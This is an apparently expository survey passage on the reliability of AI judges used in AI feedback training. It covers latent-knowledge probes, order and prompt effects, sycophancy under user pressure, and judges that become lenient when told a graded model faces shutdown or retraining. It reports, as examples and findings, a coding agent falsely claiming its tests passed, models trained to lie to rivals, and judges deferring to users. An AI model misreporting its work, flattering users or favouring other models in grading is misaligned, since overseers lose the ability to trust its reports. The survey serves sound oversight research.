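The comparison with the vault is loose in some respects. Training gives the reporter one way of answering, whereas a judge can answer like a layperson under one prompt and like a specialist under another. This is an advantage because it is easy to try another prompt, but the developer still needs a way to choose between prompts. The theorems are about models trained to do as well as possible on an evaluator's feedback, so they apply only loosely to a prompted judge and fit the policy better.

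The bigger difference is that a judge reads a text and doesn't have to predict events. The vault's predictor must represent tampering to predict the video correctly, but a judge can give a verdict on the two proofs without registering the sign error. The claim that it "knew" about the error therefore needs separate evidence. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. The proof example could meet all three conditions, but a comparison of two condolence letters probably can't meet the second, and it's unclear what an honest verdict on them would be.

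### What the judge knows and what the policy knew

"Latent" is always relative to an observer. Friedl and colleagues use it for facts hidden from whoever is questioning a model, whether or not the model observes those facts directly. In AI feedback, facts can be hidden from the developer, who relies on the judge to assess answers, and from the judge, which has to assess what the policy wrote.

Suppose the policy is a coding agent that runs a set of tests, two of which fail, and then writes that everything passed. The judge receives only this final message. Even if the judge is an exact copy of the policy, its activations contain no record of the failed tests, because a model's activations depend on its input as well as its weights. Neither prompting nor probing the judge can recover that information. The developer would have to show the judge the test log, or examine the policy's activations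 from when it wrote the message.

Access to the same text doesn't guarantee the same knowledge either. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone operator who receives the raw readings from the drone's laser sensor but can't interpret them. A small judge grading a large policy's mathematics may be in the same position. Conversely, a judge sometimes spots a mistake that the policy missed.

| Does the policy represent the flaw? | Does the judge represent it? | Does the verdict reflect it? | What could help |
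|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Give the judge more evidence, or examine the policy |
| No | No | No | A more capable judge, or an outside check |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | A better prompt, or a method that reads the judge's activations |
| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Nothing more needed for this flaw |

Only the third row is an internal-output gap in the judge. From the reward alone, the first three rows look the same.

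The gap also makes the first theorem's conclusion worse. Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator rewards its own best guess, but a judge with an internal-output gap sometimes rewards something else. In those cases, a policy that fits the judge's feedback perfectly will match its verdicts, so it won't even simulate the judge's beliefs.

### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to ignore the verdict and look for the knowledge in the activations. An ordinary probe needs labels, which are missing for the answers that people can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a clear question, "no" is wrong.

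Applied to a judge, the method would work like this:

1. Write each question twice, for example "Is the first answer better? Yes" and "Is the first answer better? No". The two versions form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both versions and save an activation vector from each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could just detect which word came last.
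4. Fit a probe that turns each vector into a probability of being true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

The probe's weights are chosen to make this loss small, on average over all the pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term is there because a probe could make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything.

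If p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, for a loss of 0.10. Outputting 0.5 twice would give a loss of 0.25. The method then averages p⁺ with 1 − p⁻ to get (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which it reads as "yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so in their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

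The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets, including movie-review sentiment and common-sense questions. Across five of the models, excluding one that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what the activations contained.

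Another of their experiments, closer to the judge's problem, put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. Most models weren't much affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt had damaged the output but left the information in the activations intact, which is what a gap between a model's internals and its output would look like. However, this result comes from only one model, on questions that people can answer.

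### Whose opinion did the probe find?

Properties other than truth can also be consistent. If we swap the two values in the worked pair, so that p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.8, the loss is still 0.10, but the answer changes from "yes" to "no". We could make this swap on any set of questions, so we can't use the loss alone to distinguish the right pattern of answers from an arbitrary one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved results of this kind. They point out that the proofs don't show that training would find a bad probe, or that a simple probe could express it, so they also ran experiments. In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect perfectly which word had been added,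 and whether a probe learned this depended on its random starting weights.

In the next experiment, which matters more for judges, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. When the prompt only described her general outlook, for texts about companies almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her view several times to produce a similarly clear result.

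A judge's prompt often contains someone like Alice, namely the user, who may have said which conclusion they want. A developer who used CCS to get around a sycophantic verdict might recover the user's opinion from the activations instead. The typical rater's opinion would satisfy the loss just as well. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. In that case, examining the judge's activations doesn't avoid the choice between the translator and the simulator, because the judge may contain both.

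### Attempts at repair

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) introduces cluster-norm, a method meant to remove distracting features. It sorts activations into groups and normalises each group separately. This can remove one prominent feature, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why CCS drifts towards prominent features. The second term of the loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps to rule out directions with little variation, where every probability is near 0.5 and consistency is meaningless, but it also favours whatever varies most. They replaced the loss with a calculation that measures consistency relative to variation and returns a ranked list of directions. Unlike CCS, the calculation has no random starting point.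 CCS's accuracy on one dataset had ranged from 49% to 90% depending on where it started.

The list can show that a dataset contains more than one contrast. On a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, where CCS did little better than guessing, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. If a judge's activations had two strong directions, one for correctness and one for agreement with the user, this method could find both. Someone would still have to work out which was which, as Schouten and Bloem did in their dataset by reading examples and checking labels.

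*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, which applied CCS, related probes and several prompting methods to Llama 3.1 models. When the prompt showed a character agreeing with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, most methods tracked the speaker's political leaning better than factual correctness, even when prompted for correctness. They were also about as confident on political value claims as on maths, so a probe's score of 0.95 on a question of values may mean very little.

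Combining many probes, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. The models were only pretrained and didn't reason in writing first, so a deployed judge might do better. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the right answers.

Elicitation also can't supply a standard that the judge doesn't have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun but told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. If a developer's idea of a good answer is unusual, they have to write it down for the judge.

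Where labels exist, the choice of examples matters a lot. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that mostly answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. With allies, "what is true" and "what the model will say" have identical labels, so a probe fitted only on those cases can't distinguish them. On rival cases, that probe scored 0.006 at ranking true above false, where 1 is perfect and 0 is exactly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. The reversal isn't inevitable, since two runs that differed only in step size and batch size scored 0.056 and 0.815. For a judge, the equivalent of the mixture would be a set of pairs in which raters or users sometimes dislike the correct answer. Developers can build such a set for arithmetic, but not easily for work that nobody can check.

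### An early attempt to reward the probe's reading

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, used such probes for training before most of these problems were known. It combined a pretrained language model with a probe on its activations and used the probe's output as a reward for "honesty", meaning only accuracy on selected questions with two possible answers. Some of the probes were fitted with labels and others without. Experiments with GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, failed, but the thesis reports that later ones with the Vicuna chat models improved accuracy on the target dataset with no loss on general language tasks.

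This design can give the policy knowledge that a verdict would leave out, but the substitution test now applies to the probe's score. If the probe has found Alice's opinion, training will teach the policy to agree with Alice. The thesis used questions with known answers, so the improvement could be measured, but it did not test the harder case.

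## Experiments that change the prompt, the order or the answer format

Researchers can also test a judge without looking at its activations. They show it the same answers twice, change only how they ask, and compare the verdicts. Because the answers are the same, any difference comes from the change in how they ask or from chance.

### Swapping the order

Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest test, because order can't affect which answer is better. Zheng and colleagues documented judges' preferences for particular positions in their 2023 paper introducing the chatbot test MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues at Google measured the effect in three sizes of the PaLM 2 model. They showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. The largest judge did this on 18% of pairs, the middle one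 on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

The favoured position also depended on the judge's size. When the judges stuck to one position, the largest chose the first in 94% of cases, while the two smaller ones chose the second in 91% and 99%. A developer therefore needs to measure the particular judge before applying a standard correction, such as marking down the first answer.

These flips put a lower limit on the judges' error rates. If one summary in each pair is better, a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. Flips on 18% of pairs therefore imply an error rate of at least 9%, averaged over the two orders, and flips on 56% imply at least 28%.

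Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested 20 judges on 2,000 pairs of answers based on a source text, such as an article to summarise. They counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 55.3%. A judge could fail on a pair either by changing its choice when the order changed or by choosing the worse answer both times, but the team also measured consistency separately. Six of the stronger judges chose the same answer in both orders 78–86% of the time when answers were very short, depending on the length of the source text. When answers averaged over 256 tokens, the range was 50–65%. If training teaches the policy to write much longer answers, the judge's verdicts may therefore become less consistent.

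### Rewording the instructions

Lee and colleagues also compared several prompts for the same judge. A short prompt essentially asked which answer was better. A detailed prompt resembled the instructions that human annotators receive, and for summaries it defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human preferences.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
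|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short, with reasoning before the verdict | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning before the verdict | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

No prompt was best for all three tasks. Worked examples helped with harmlessness but not with the other two tasks. Adding eight of them to the detailed prompt for judging summaries cut agreement to 69.8%.

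Most of these differences are small, but prompts with similar agreement rates can still produce different verdicts on many pairs. Verdicts from the short and detailed prompts matched people's on 76.1% and 77.4% of summary pairs. The two sets of verdicts must therefore differ on at least 1.3% of pairs, and they differ on 46.5% if no pair was misjudged under both prompts. Developers who want to measure prompt sensitivity need to compare the verdicts pair by pair.

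The choice of prompt can also affect the policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. However, the reward model used to train the second policy agreed with people less often on new pairs, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the first policy's reward model. They trained only one policy per prompt, so the result may not generalise.

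Xu and colleagues tried simplifying the judges' instructions. The full version told judges to check whether a refusal to answer was justified, then compare the answers on faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness, in that order. In a second run, each judge received only the criterion that separated the two answers. This helped most with conciseness and with recognising justified refusals, but overall gains were small, and the judges remained about as inconsistent when the order of the answers changed. Confusion about which criterion to apply was therefore not the main cause of this inconsistency.

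*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) varied whether the prompt defined a criterion such as harmlessness with a paragraph, a phrase or nothing at all. Longer definitions tended to make repeated scores more consistent, but the pattern was not clear.

All these comparisons changed the content of the instructions as well as their wording. A judge that changes its verdict after receiving a definition of coverage may be applying the new definition correctly. A stricter test would use two versions of a constitution that mean the same thing, so the judge would have no good reason to change its verdict.

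### Changing the scale or the labels

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They rescaled the scores to the same range and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 if each item gets the same rescaled score every time and near 0 if the scores on different scales are unrelated.

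Averaged over the six judges, the ICC was 0.958 on a set of moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench's open-ended questions. On MT-Bench, the judges' ICCs ranged from 0.479 for Mistral 7B to 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the team sampled the scores at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at 1 a judge can give different scores to the same prompt.

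A low ICC doesn't always matter for training. Suppose a judge's rescaled scores are all 0.1 higher on one scale than on another. The ICC falls, but GRPO only compares answers within a group, so training doesn't change. Stretching all the scores by the same factor makes no difference either. A change of scale affects GRPO only if it reorders the answers or alters the relative gaps between them, and the ICC doesn't distinguish these changes from harmless ones.

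Li and colleagues also compared the judges with twelve graduate students on 150 items. The judges' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale, with an ICC of 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues recommend treating the scale as a design choice, which seems right, but the case for 0–5 in particular is weaker. On MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did best, and for Llama at a temperature of 0.1, 0–5 beat 0–10 by only 0.007.

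Replacing numbers with words can have a much larger effect. Lee, Hong and Thorne used four formats: a score from 1 to 5, a score from 1 to 10, five labels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows results from a small experiment on harmlessness. The first column of results gives the agreement across five repeats of one format, and the others give the agreement between two formats.

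| Judge | Temperature | 1–5, repeated | 1–5 and 1–10 | 1–5 and agreement labels | Yes/no and 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.788 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.688 | 0.254 | 0.213 |

At the low temperature, Llama gave almost the same score each time for the same prompt, but its scores were only weakly related to the labels it chose for the same answers. Chance explains little of this mismatch. GPT-4 was far more consistent, and both models are old, so current judges may do better.

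### Asking again, or asking another judge

Even an identical prompt can produce different verdicts. In the main experiment by Lee, Hong and Thorne, five judges scored 1,000 items for each of four criteria, scoring every item five times. Mistral 7B was the most consistent overall. GPT-3.5, the strongest of the five on MT-Bench, was less consistent than Mistral on everything but helpfulness, so a judge's general ability is a poor predictor of its consistency. Li and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues (2025) found that leading judges also failed to keep consistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

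Replacing the judge can change the results even more. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to label sycophantic answers from assistants that retrieve notes about a user's earlier statements. When one small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, answered with all the notes removed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 6.67% of its answers sycophantic, and GPT-4o-mini, given the same instructions, labelled 35.30% of the same answers sycophantic.

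This is one of the larger gaps in the study. Some of it may come from ambiguous answers that neither endorse nor correct a user's false belief, which the judges seemed to treat differently. But GPT-4o-mini also contradicted itself on factual questions, marking 11.6% of answers as both correct and endorsing the misconception, which the other two judges almost never did. One of these answers had explained that camels' humps store mainly fat and that the belief that they store water is a misconception. These contradictions made up 16% of GPT-4o-mini's sycophancy labels on the factual questions, so they explain only part of its higher rate.

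In 15 comparisons, the judges disagreed about which of two defences against sycophancy worked better. This is more than a constant difference in strictness, which would hardly affect a policy trained by comparing answers within groups.

On some tasks, judges also disagree with one another more than people do. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the twelve students' scores on MT-Bench had a panel reliability of 0.899, compared with 0.632 for the six judges. The student panel was twice as large, which raises its reliability, but by the standard formula twelve such judges would reach only about 0.77. On moral choices, the two panels were about equally reliable.

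### What contradictory verdicts can show

Suppose a judge prefers answer A under one prompt and answer B under an equivalent one. A and B can't each be better than the other, so at most one verdict reflects the judge's best assessment. A developer who used only the prompt that produced the other verdict would have trained the policy on a judgement that the judge could have improved on. Researchers can conclude this without access to the judge's activations and without knowing which answer is better.

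These experiments depend on the prompts being equivalent. Two orders of the same pair of answers are equivalent, and scores out of 5 and out of 100 are nearly so. A yes-or-no question and a ten-point scale are less equivalent, because a judge could consistently score an answer 6 for harmlessness without having a fixed view on whether 6 counts as a "yes".

Contradictory verdicts can't show that the judge has a best assessment. One judge might represent answer A as better but have its verdict swayed by position, while another might represent no difference between the answers and choose by position. Both judges' verdicts would flip when the order changed, but only the first judge has latent knowledge that a better method could recover.

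The second possibility is especially plausible for questions of value. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) review several studies in which a model's measured values varied with the question's format. They point out that a questionnaire forces a model to pick an option and then records the pick as a preference. A pairwise verdict has the same weakness, because the software converts the probabilities of "1" and "2" into a label whether or not the judge has a view.

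The significance of a flipped verdict depends on the pair being compared. A flip between two equally good condolence letters is no sign of hidden knowledge. A flip between a correct proof and a faulty one is more interesting, but the judge may have missed the fault both times and chosen for some other reason. Researchers have to examine the judge's activations to tell whether it noticed the fault, and some have tried to predict order flips from those activations.

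Consistency, for its part, is no proof of accuracy, since a judge that always rewards flattery would pass all of these tests.

### Repairs that use only the judge's output

A developer can average verdicts over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. This removes order flips, because the average is the same whichever order comes first. Whether it also improves accuracy depends on how the position bias works.

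In the simplest case, position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the answer it favours. In the earlier example, a judge gave answer A a probability of 0.70 when A came first and 0.40 when it came second. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average, 0.22, is the preference for A based on content, and half their difference, 0.63, is the bonus for coming first. The effect of position was almost three times that of content, but the average still favours A. If the bias always worked this way, averaging the log-odds from the two orders would cancel it exactly.

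Real biases needn't be so regular. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 55 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 20, and flips on 25. If the order is chosen at random, it is right on 67.5 pairs on average. Averaging over both orders can't change the verdict on the 75 consistent pairs, so the judge will be right on between 55 and 80. Averaging improves its accuracy only if it tends to be more confident in the order where it is right. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether averaging raised agreement with people.

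Averaging also hides how much the verdicts disagree. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for answer A average to a label of 0.5, and so do two probabilities of 0.5. The first pair contains a confident mistake, which a developer may want to investigate before training on the label.

For single-answer scoring, the software can compute the expected score from the judge's token probabilities, as in direct RLAIF. This can distinguish answers that have the same most likely score. For example, if two answers each have a 0.6 probability of scoring 7, and the remaining 0.4 goes to 8 for one and to 6 for the other, their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. The calculation also removes sampling noise, but it can't correct a bias that comes from the prompt or the scale.

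Lee and colleagues used expected scores as rewards without testing them against single scores, but another experiment gives indirect evidence on how the two compare. Lee, Hong and Thorne averaged five scores that their judges had produced without written reasoning, which approximates the expected score. For Llama's harmlessness scores, averaging raised the correlation with GPT-4's scores from 0.42 to 0.52. If the noise in each score is independent, averaging more samples would raise it to at most about 0.56. Mistral's scores were already consistent, and their correlation rose by only 0.01. These gains show closer agreement with a stronger judge, not necessarily better judgment, because the scores weren't compared with human ratings.

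Repeated sampling has worked less well when the judge reasons in writing first. With Lee and colleagues' best prompt for summaries, the judge matched people on 78.0% of pairs when it always took the most likely next token. Averaging the verdicts from 16 sampled lines of reasoning lowered this to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0. In one example, a judge at the higher temperature credited a detail about a kitten's infection to the wrong summary and changed its verdict. The experiment changed both the temperature and the number of samples, so it doesn't show that averaging itself lowered agreement. Using 16 samples instead of 4 made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over ten samples and also found little effect.

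Voting can make verdicts more repeatable without making them more accurate. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a pair, a majority of three votes will be right 78% of the time. On a pair where the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right 22% of the time. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, overall accuracy stays at 50%.

Judges are modestly more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, reasoning raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points with the short prompt and by at most 0.6 with the detailed one. It didn't eliminate order effects, since the flip rates of 18%, 21% and 56% come from judges that reasoned first. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, so averaging over the two orders will turn more of the remaining flips into ties.

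Models trained to reason at length do better overall, but not on every criterion. Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained this way, which judged 51.4% of pairs correctly in both orders, up from 47.0%. Much of the gain came from recognising unjustified refusals, where the score rose from 71.6% to 89.6%. The reasoning version did slightly worse on conciseness.

A judge's written reasons may not support its verdict either. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations from six judges. When they counted only verdicts based on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the same test.

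The last of these repairs is to use a panel of judges. Xu and colleagues combined three judges by majority vote and found that the panel rarely beat its strongest member. They attribute this to weak agreement between the judges, whose alpha barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best category of pairs. But voting works best when judges make different mistakes, provided each is usually right, and these judges weren't. The three large ones were right in both orders on 39.6%, 41.9% and 51.4% of pairs. If their results were independent, at least two of them would be right on only about 41% of pairs.

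A panel can still correct an error that only one member makes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash both labelled the camel answer correct and not sycophantic, so they would have outvoted GPT-4o-mini. But if most of the panel favours flattery, the majority verdict will too.

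## Experiments that add social pressure, stated consequences or irrelevant cues

A judge's prompt often contains details besides the instructions and answers, such as the user's opinion or mood, a note about what the grades are for, or a label naming the author of each answer. Researchers test whether these details affect the verdict by adding or removing them while keeping the judged text the same.

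These experiments bear more directly on the internal-output gap than order swaps do. When a judge's choice flips with the order of the answers, neither order is neutral, and the judge may have no view. With social pressure, the natural baseline is the model's assessment when nobody is pressing it. Suppose a model says an answer is wrong when asked neutrally, but says the same answer is correct after a user objects. The model was able to find the fault in the answer, but its second verdict doesn't reflect this.

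This reasoning holds only if the added detail isn't evidence. A good counterargument should sometimes change a judge's verdict, but a user's loneliness has no bearing on whether the user behaved badly. Like order swaps, these experiments can't show whether a judge under pressure still represented the fault.

### The same argument from a user and in front of a judge

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether eight models treat an argument differently when it comes from a user. The models first answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. For each model, the researchers selected questions on which another model gave a different answer, about half of which the first model had answered correctly. In the conversational version, they sent the other model's full reasoning as the user's next message. In the judging version, they gave the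 first model the question, its own answer and the other model's answer in one prompt, and asked it to pick the more accurate answer.

Most of the models were less deferential as judges than in conversation. On average, the models overall adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time as judges. Where their original answer was right, they abandoned it in 45% of conversations and 31% of judgments. The rate fell most for Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.0% to 56.5%. DeepSeek V3's rate fell only from 36.5% to 31.7%, which was not statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.6% to 46.1%.

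The conversational message was fairly neutral, since it asked the model to assess some reasoning. A bare assertion changed models' answers much more often. When the user wrote only that the answer "should be C", models switched 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers.

Accuracy changed much less than deference did. The rival answer was right whenever the original was wrong, so we can estimate that models ended up with the right answer about 62% of the time when judging, 61% with the full argument and 59% with the bare assertion, assuming they never switched to a third option. Models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of pressure. Pressure mainly made them more likely to give way, and they kept most of their ability to tell a good challenge from a bad one.

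Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, studied cases where the user doesn't argue. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and wondered if they had behaved badly. They presented each post in two ways, once with a request to comment on the narrator's actions and once as the user's own message. One poster had served on a jury, recognised the defendant as someone he disliked in college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when asked about the narrator, but when replying to the juror himself, it suggested that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

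When addressing the user, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. The opposite change, from approving of the narrator to criticizing the user, was much rarer, and Claude never made it. The withholding rates probably overstate deference, because only the version about the narrator asked for an evaluation. A model that replied to the user without evaluating anything would count as having withheld its criticism.

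A further test avoids this problem by having the post always come from the user. The researchers added a description of the user's recent mood to the system prompt. Loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points, while Claude and Llama changed least. But Claude's rate rose by 16 points when the user mentioned their distress in an earlier message instead of the system prompt describing it.

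Both experiments give a reason to prefer a model's judgments of third parties over its replies to users. A judge in AI feedback reads about the user as a third party, but it often reads the user's whole conversation, including any moods and opinions the user expresses. Neither experiment tested a judge on such conversations.

### Arguing with a judge after its verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested how firmly nine recent models hold their verdicts. The models classified borderline items from six datasets, for instance as safe or unsafe, or as written by a person or an AI. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. Scripted challenges expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to expert authority or falsely claimed that three reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another model read the conversation and wrote a new argument each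 turn.

Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt, without any challenge, altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted challenges altered 25–71%, and the adaptive persuader altered 62–91%. The table averages over all types of challenge and shows which judges reasoned before answering.

| Judge | Reasoning switched on | Verdicts kept under pressure |
|---|---|---|
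| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | Yes | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 70% |
| Grok 4.1 | No | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 51% |
| GPT-5 | No | 42% |

The three most resistant judges were the only three that reasoned. They come from two companies, so other differences in training could explain the result, but the gap between the two versions of Grok suggests that reasoning helped.

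Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge when nobody challenged it, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Tests of repetition and order would have missed much of this weakness.

Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the dataset's label, compared with 70% under the adaptive persuader. The researchers conclude that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, but that may be too strong. A judge that is initially right on 60% of yes-or-no items and flips at random will also be moving away from the right answer in 60% of its flips. Still, the pressure brought no net improvement. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, where the models began with about as many wrong answers as right ones, roughly 60% of the switches after a full argument were corrections.

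These rates also don't estimate how often judges err in training, where a judge usually gives one verdict and nobody replies. Using borderline items raised the rates too. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, scripted pressure changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, though the persuader was as successful as before. Verdicts were most likely to flip on items where the nine judges had initially disagreed. Pressure therefore seems to work best where a judge is unsure, and we may learn less from it about cases where a judge clearly represents the right answer.

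### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges grade differently when their prompt says the grades will decide what happens to the graded model. The test used 1,520 fixed responses. Some were safe answers or refusals, some were openly harmful, and others were borderline, such as an explanation, without warnings, of which household chemicals react dangerously. Three judges marked each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One was neutral. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

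The table shows how often the judges marked borderline responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, and the change in percentage points under each other prompt. HarmBench and WildGuard are collections of prompts for testing safety.

| Judge | Prompts from | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
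| DeepSeek-R1 32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

The bias towards leniency that Gupta and colleagues describe as consistent was consistent only on HarmBench. Averaged over all judges, response types and consequences, the shift in their detailed results was −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard. Qwen became slightly stricter on WildGuard's borderline responses. On a third set, made up of general questions, the judges mostly became harsher on refusals and more lenient on flawed answers, with a drop of 12.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 in the deployment condition.

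The team expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter and call the opposite result a paradox. But leniency helps the graded model in all three cases, either by sparing it from retraining or shutdown or by getting it deployed, so a judge that favoured the graded model would produce this pattern. A judge that reacted to the evaluation setting might also produce it, because all three prompts announced an important evaluation and the neutral prompt didn't. A prompt that announced the evaluation without giving any consequences would help separate these explanations.

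The leniency was greater for borderline responses than for good ones. This matters when training compares responses within groups, because uniform leniency would hardly affect such training. On HarmBench, the deployment prompt cut DeepSeek-R1's rate of unsafe verdicts from 33.1% to 23.3% for borderline responses, but only from 9.4% to 8.1% for good ones. The gap between the two rates shrank from about 24 points to 15, so training a policy on these verdicts would discourage borderline answers less.

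### Labels about the author

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each pair gave invented details of each text's source or date, or of its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped these labels between the texts.

The verdict shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a judge picked the first text under one assignment of labels and how often it did so with the labels swapped. A shift of 0 means the labels had no overall effect. The table shows the shifts for stories and, in brackets, the percentage of the judges' written reasons that mentioned the label.

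| Judge | Recent over old | Educated over uneducated author | Human over AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
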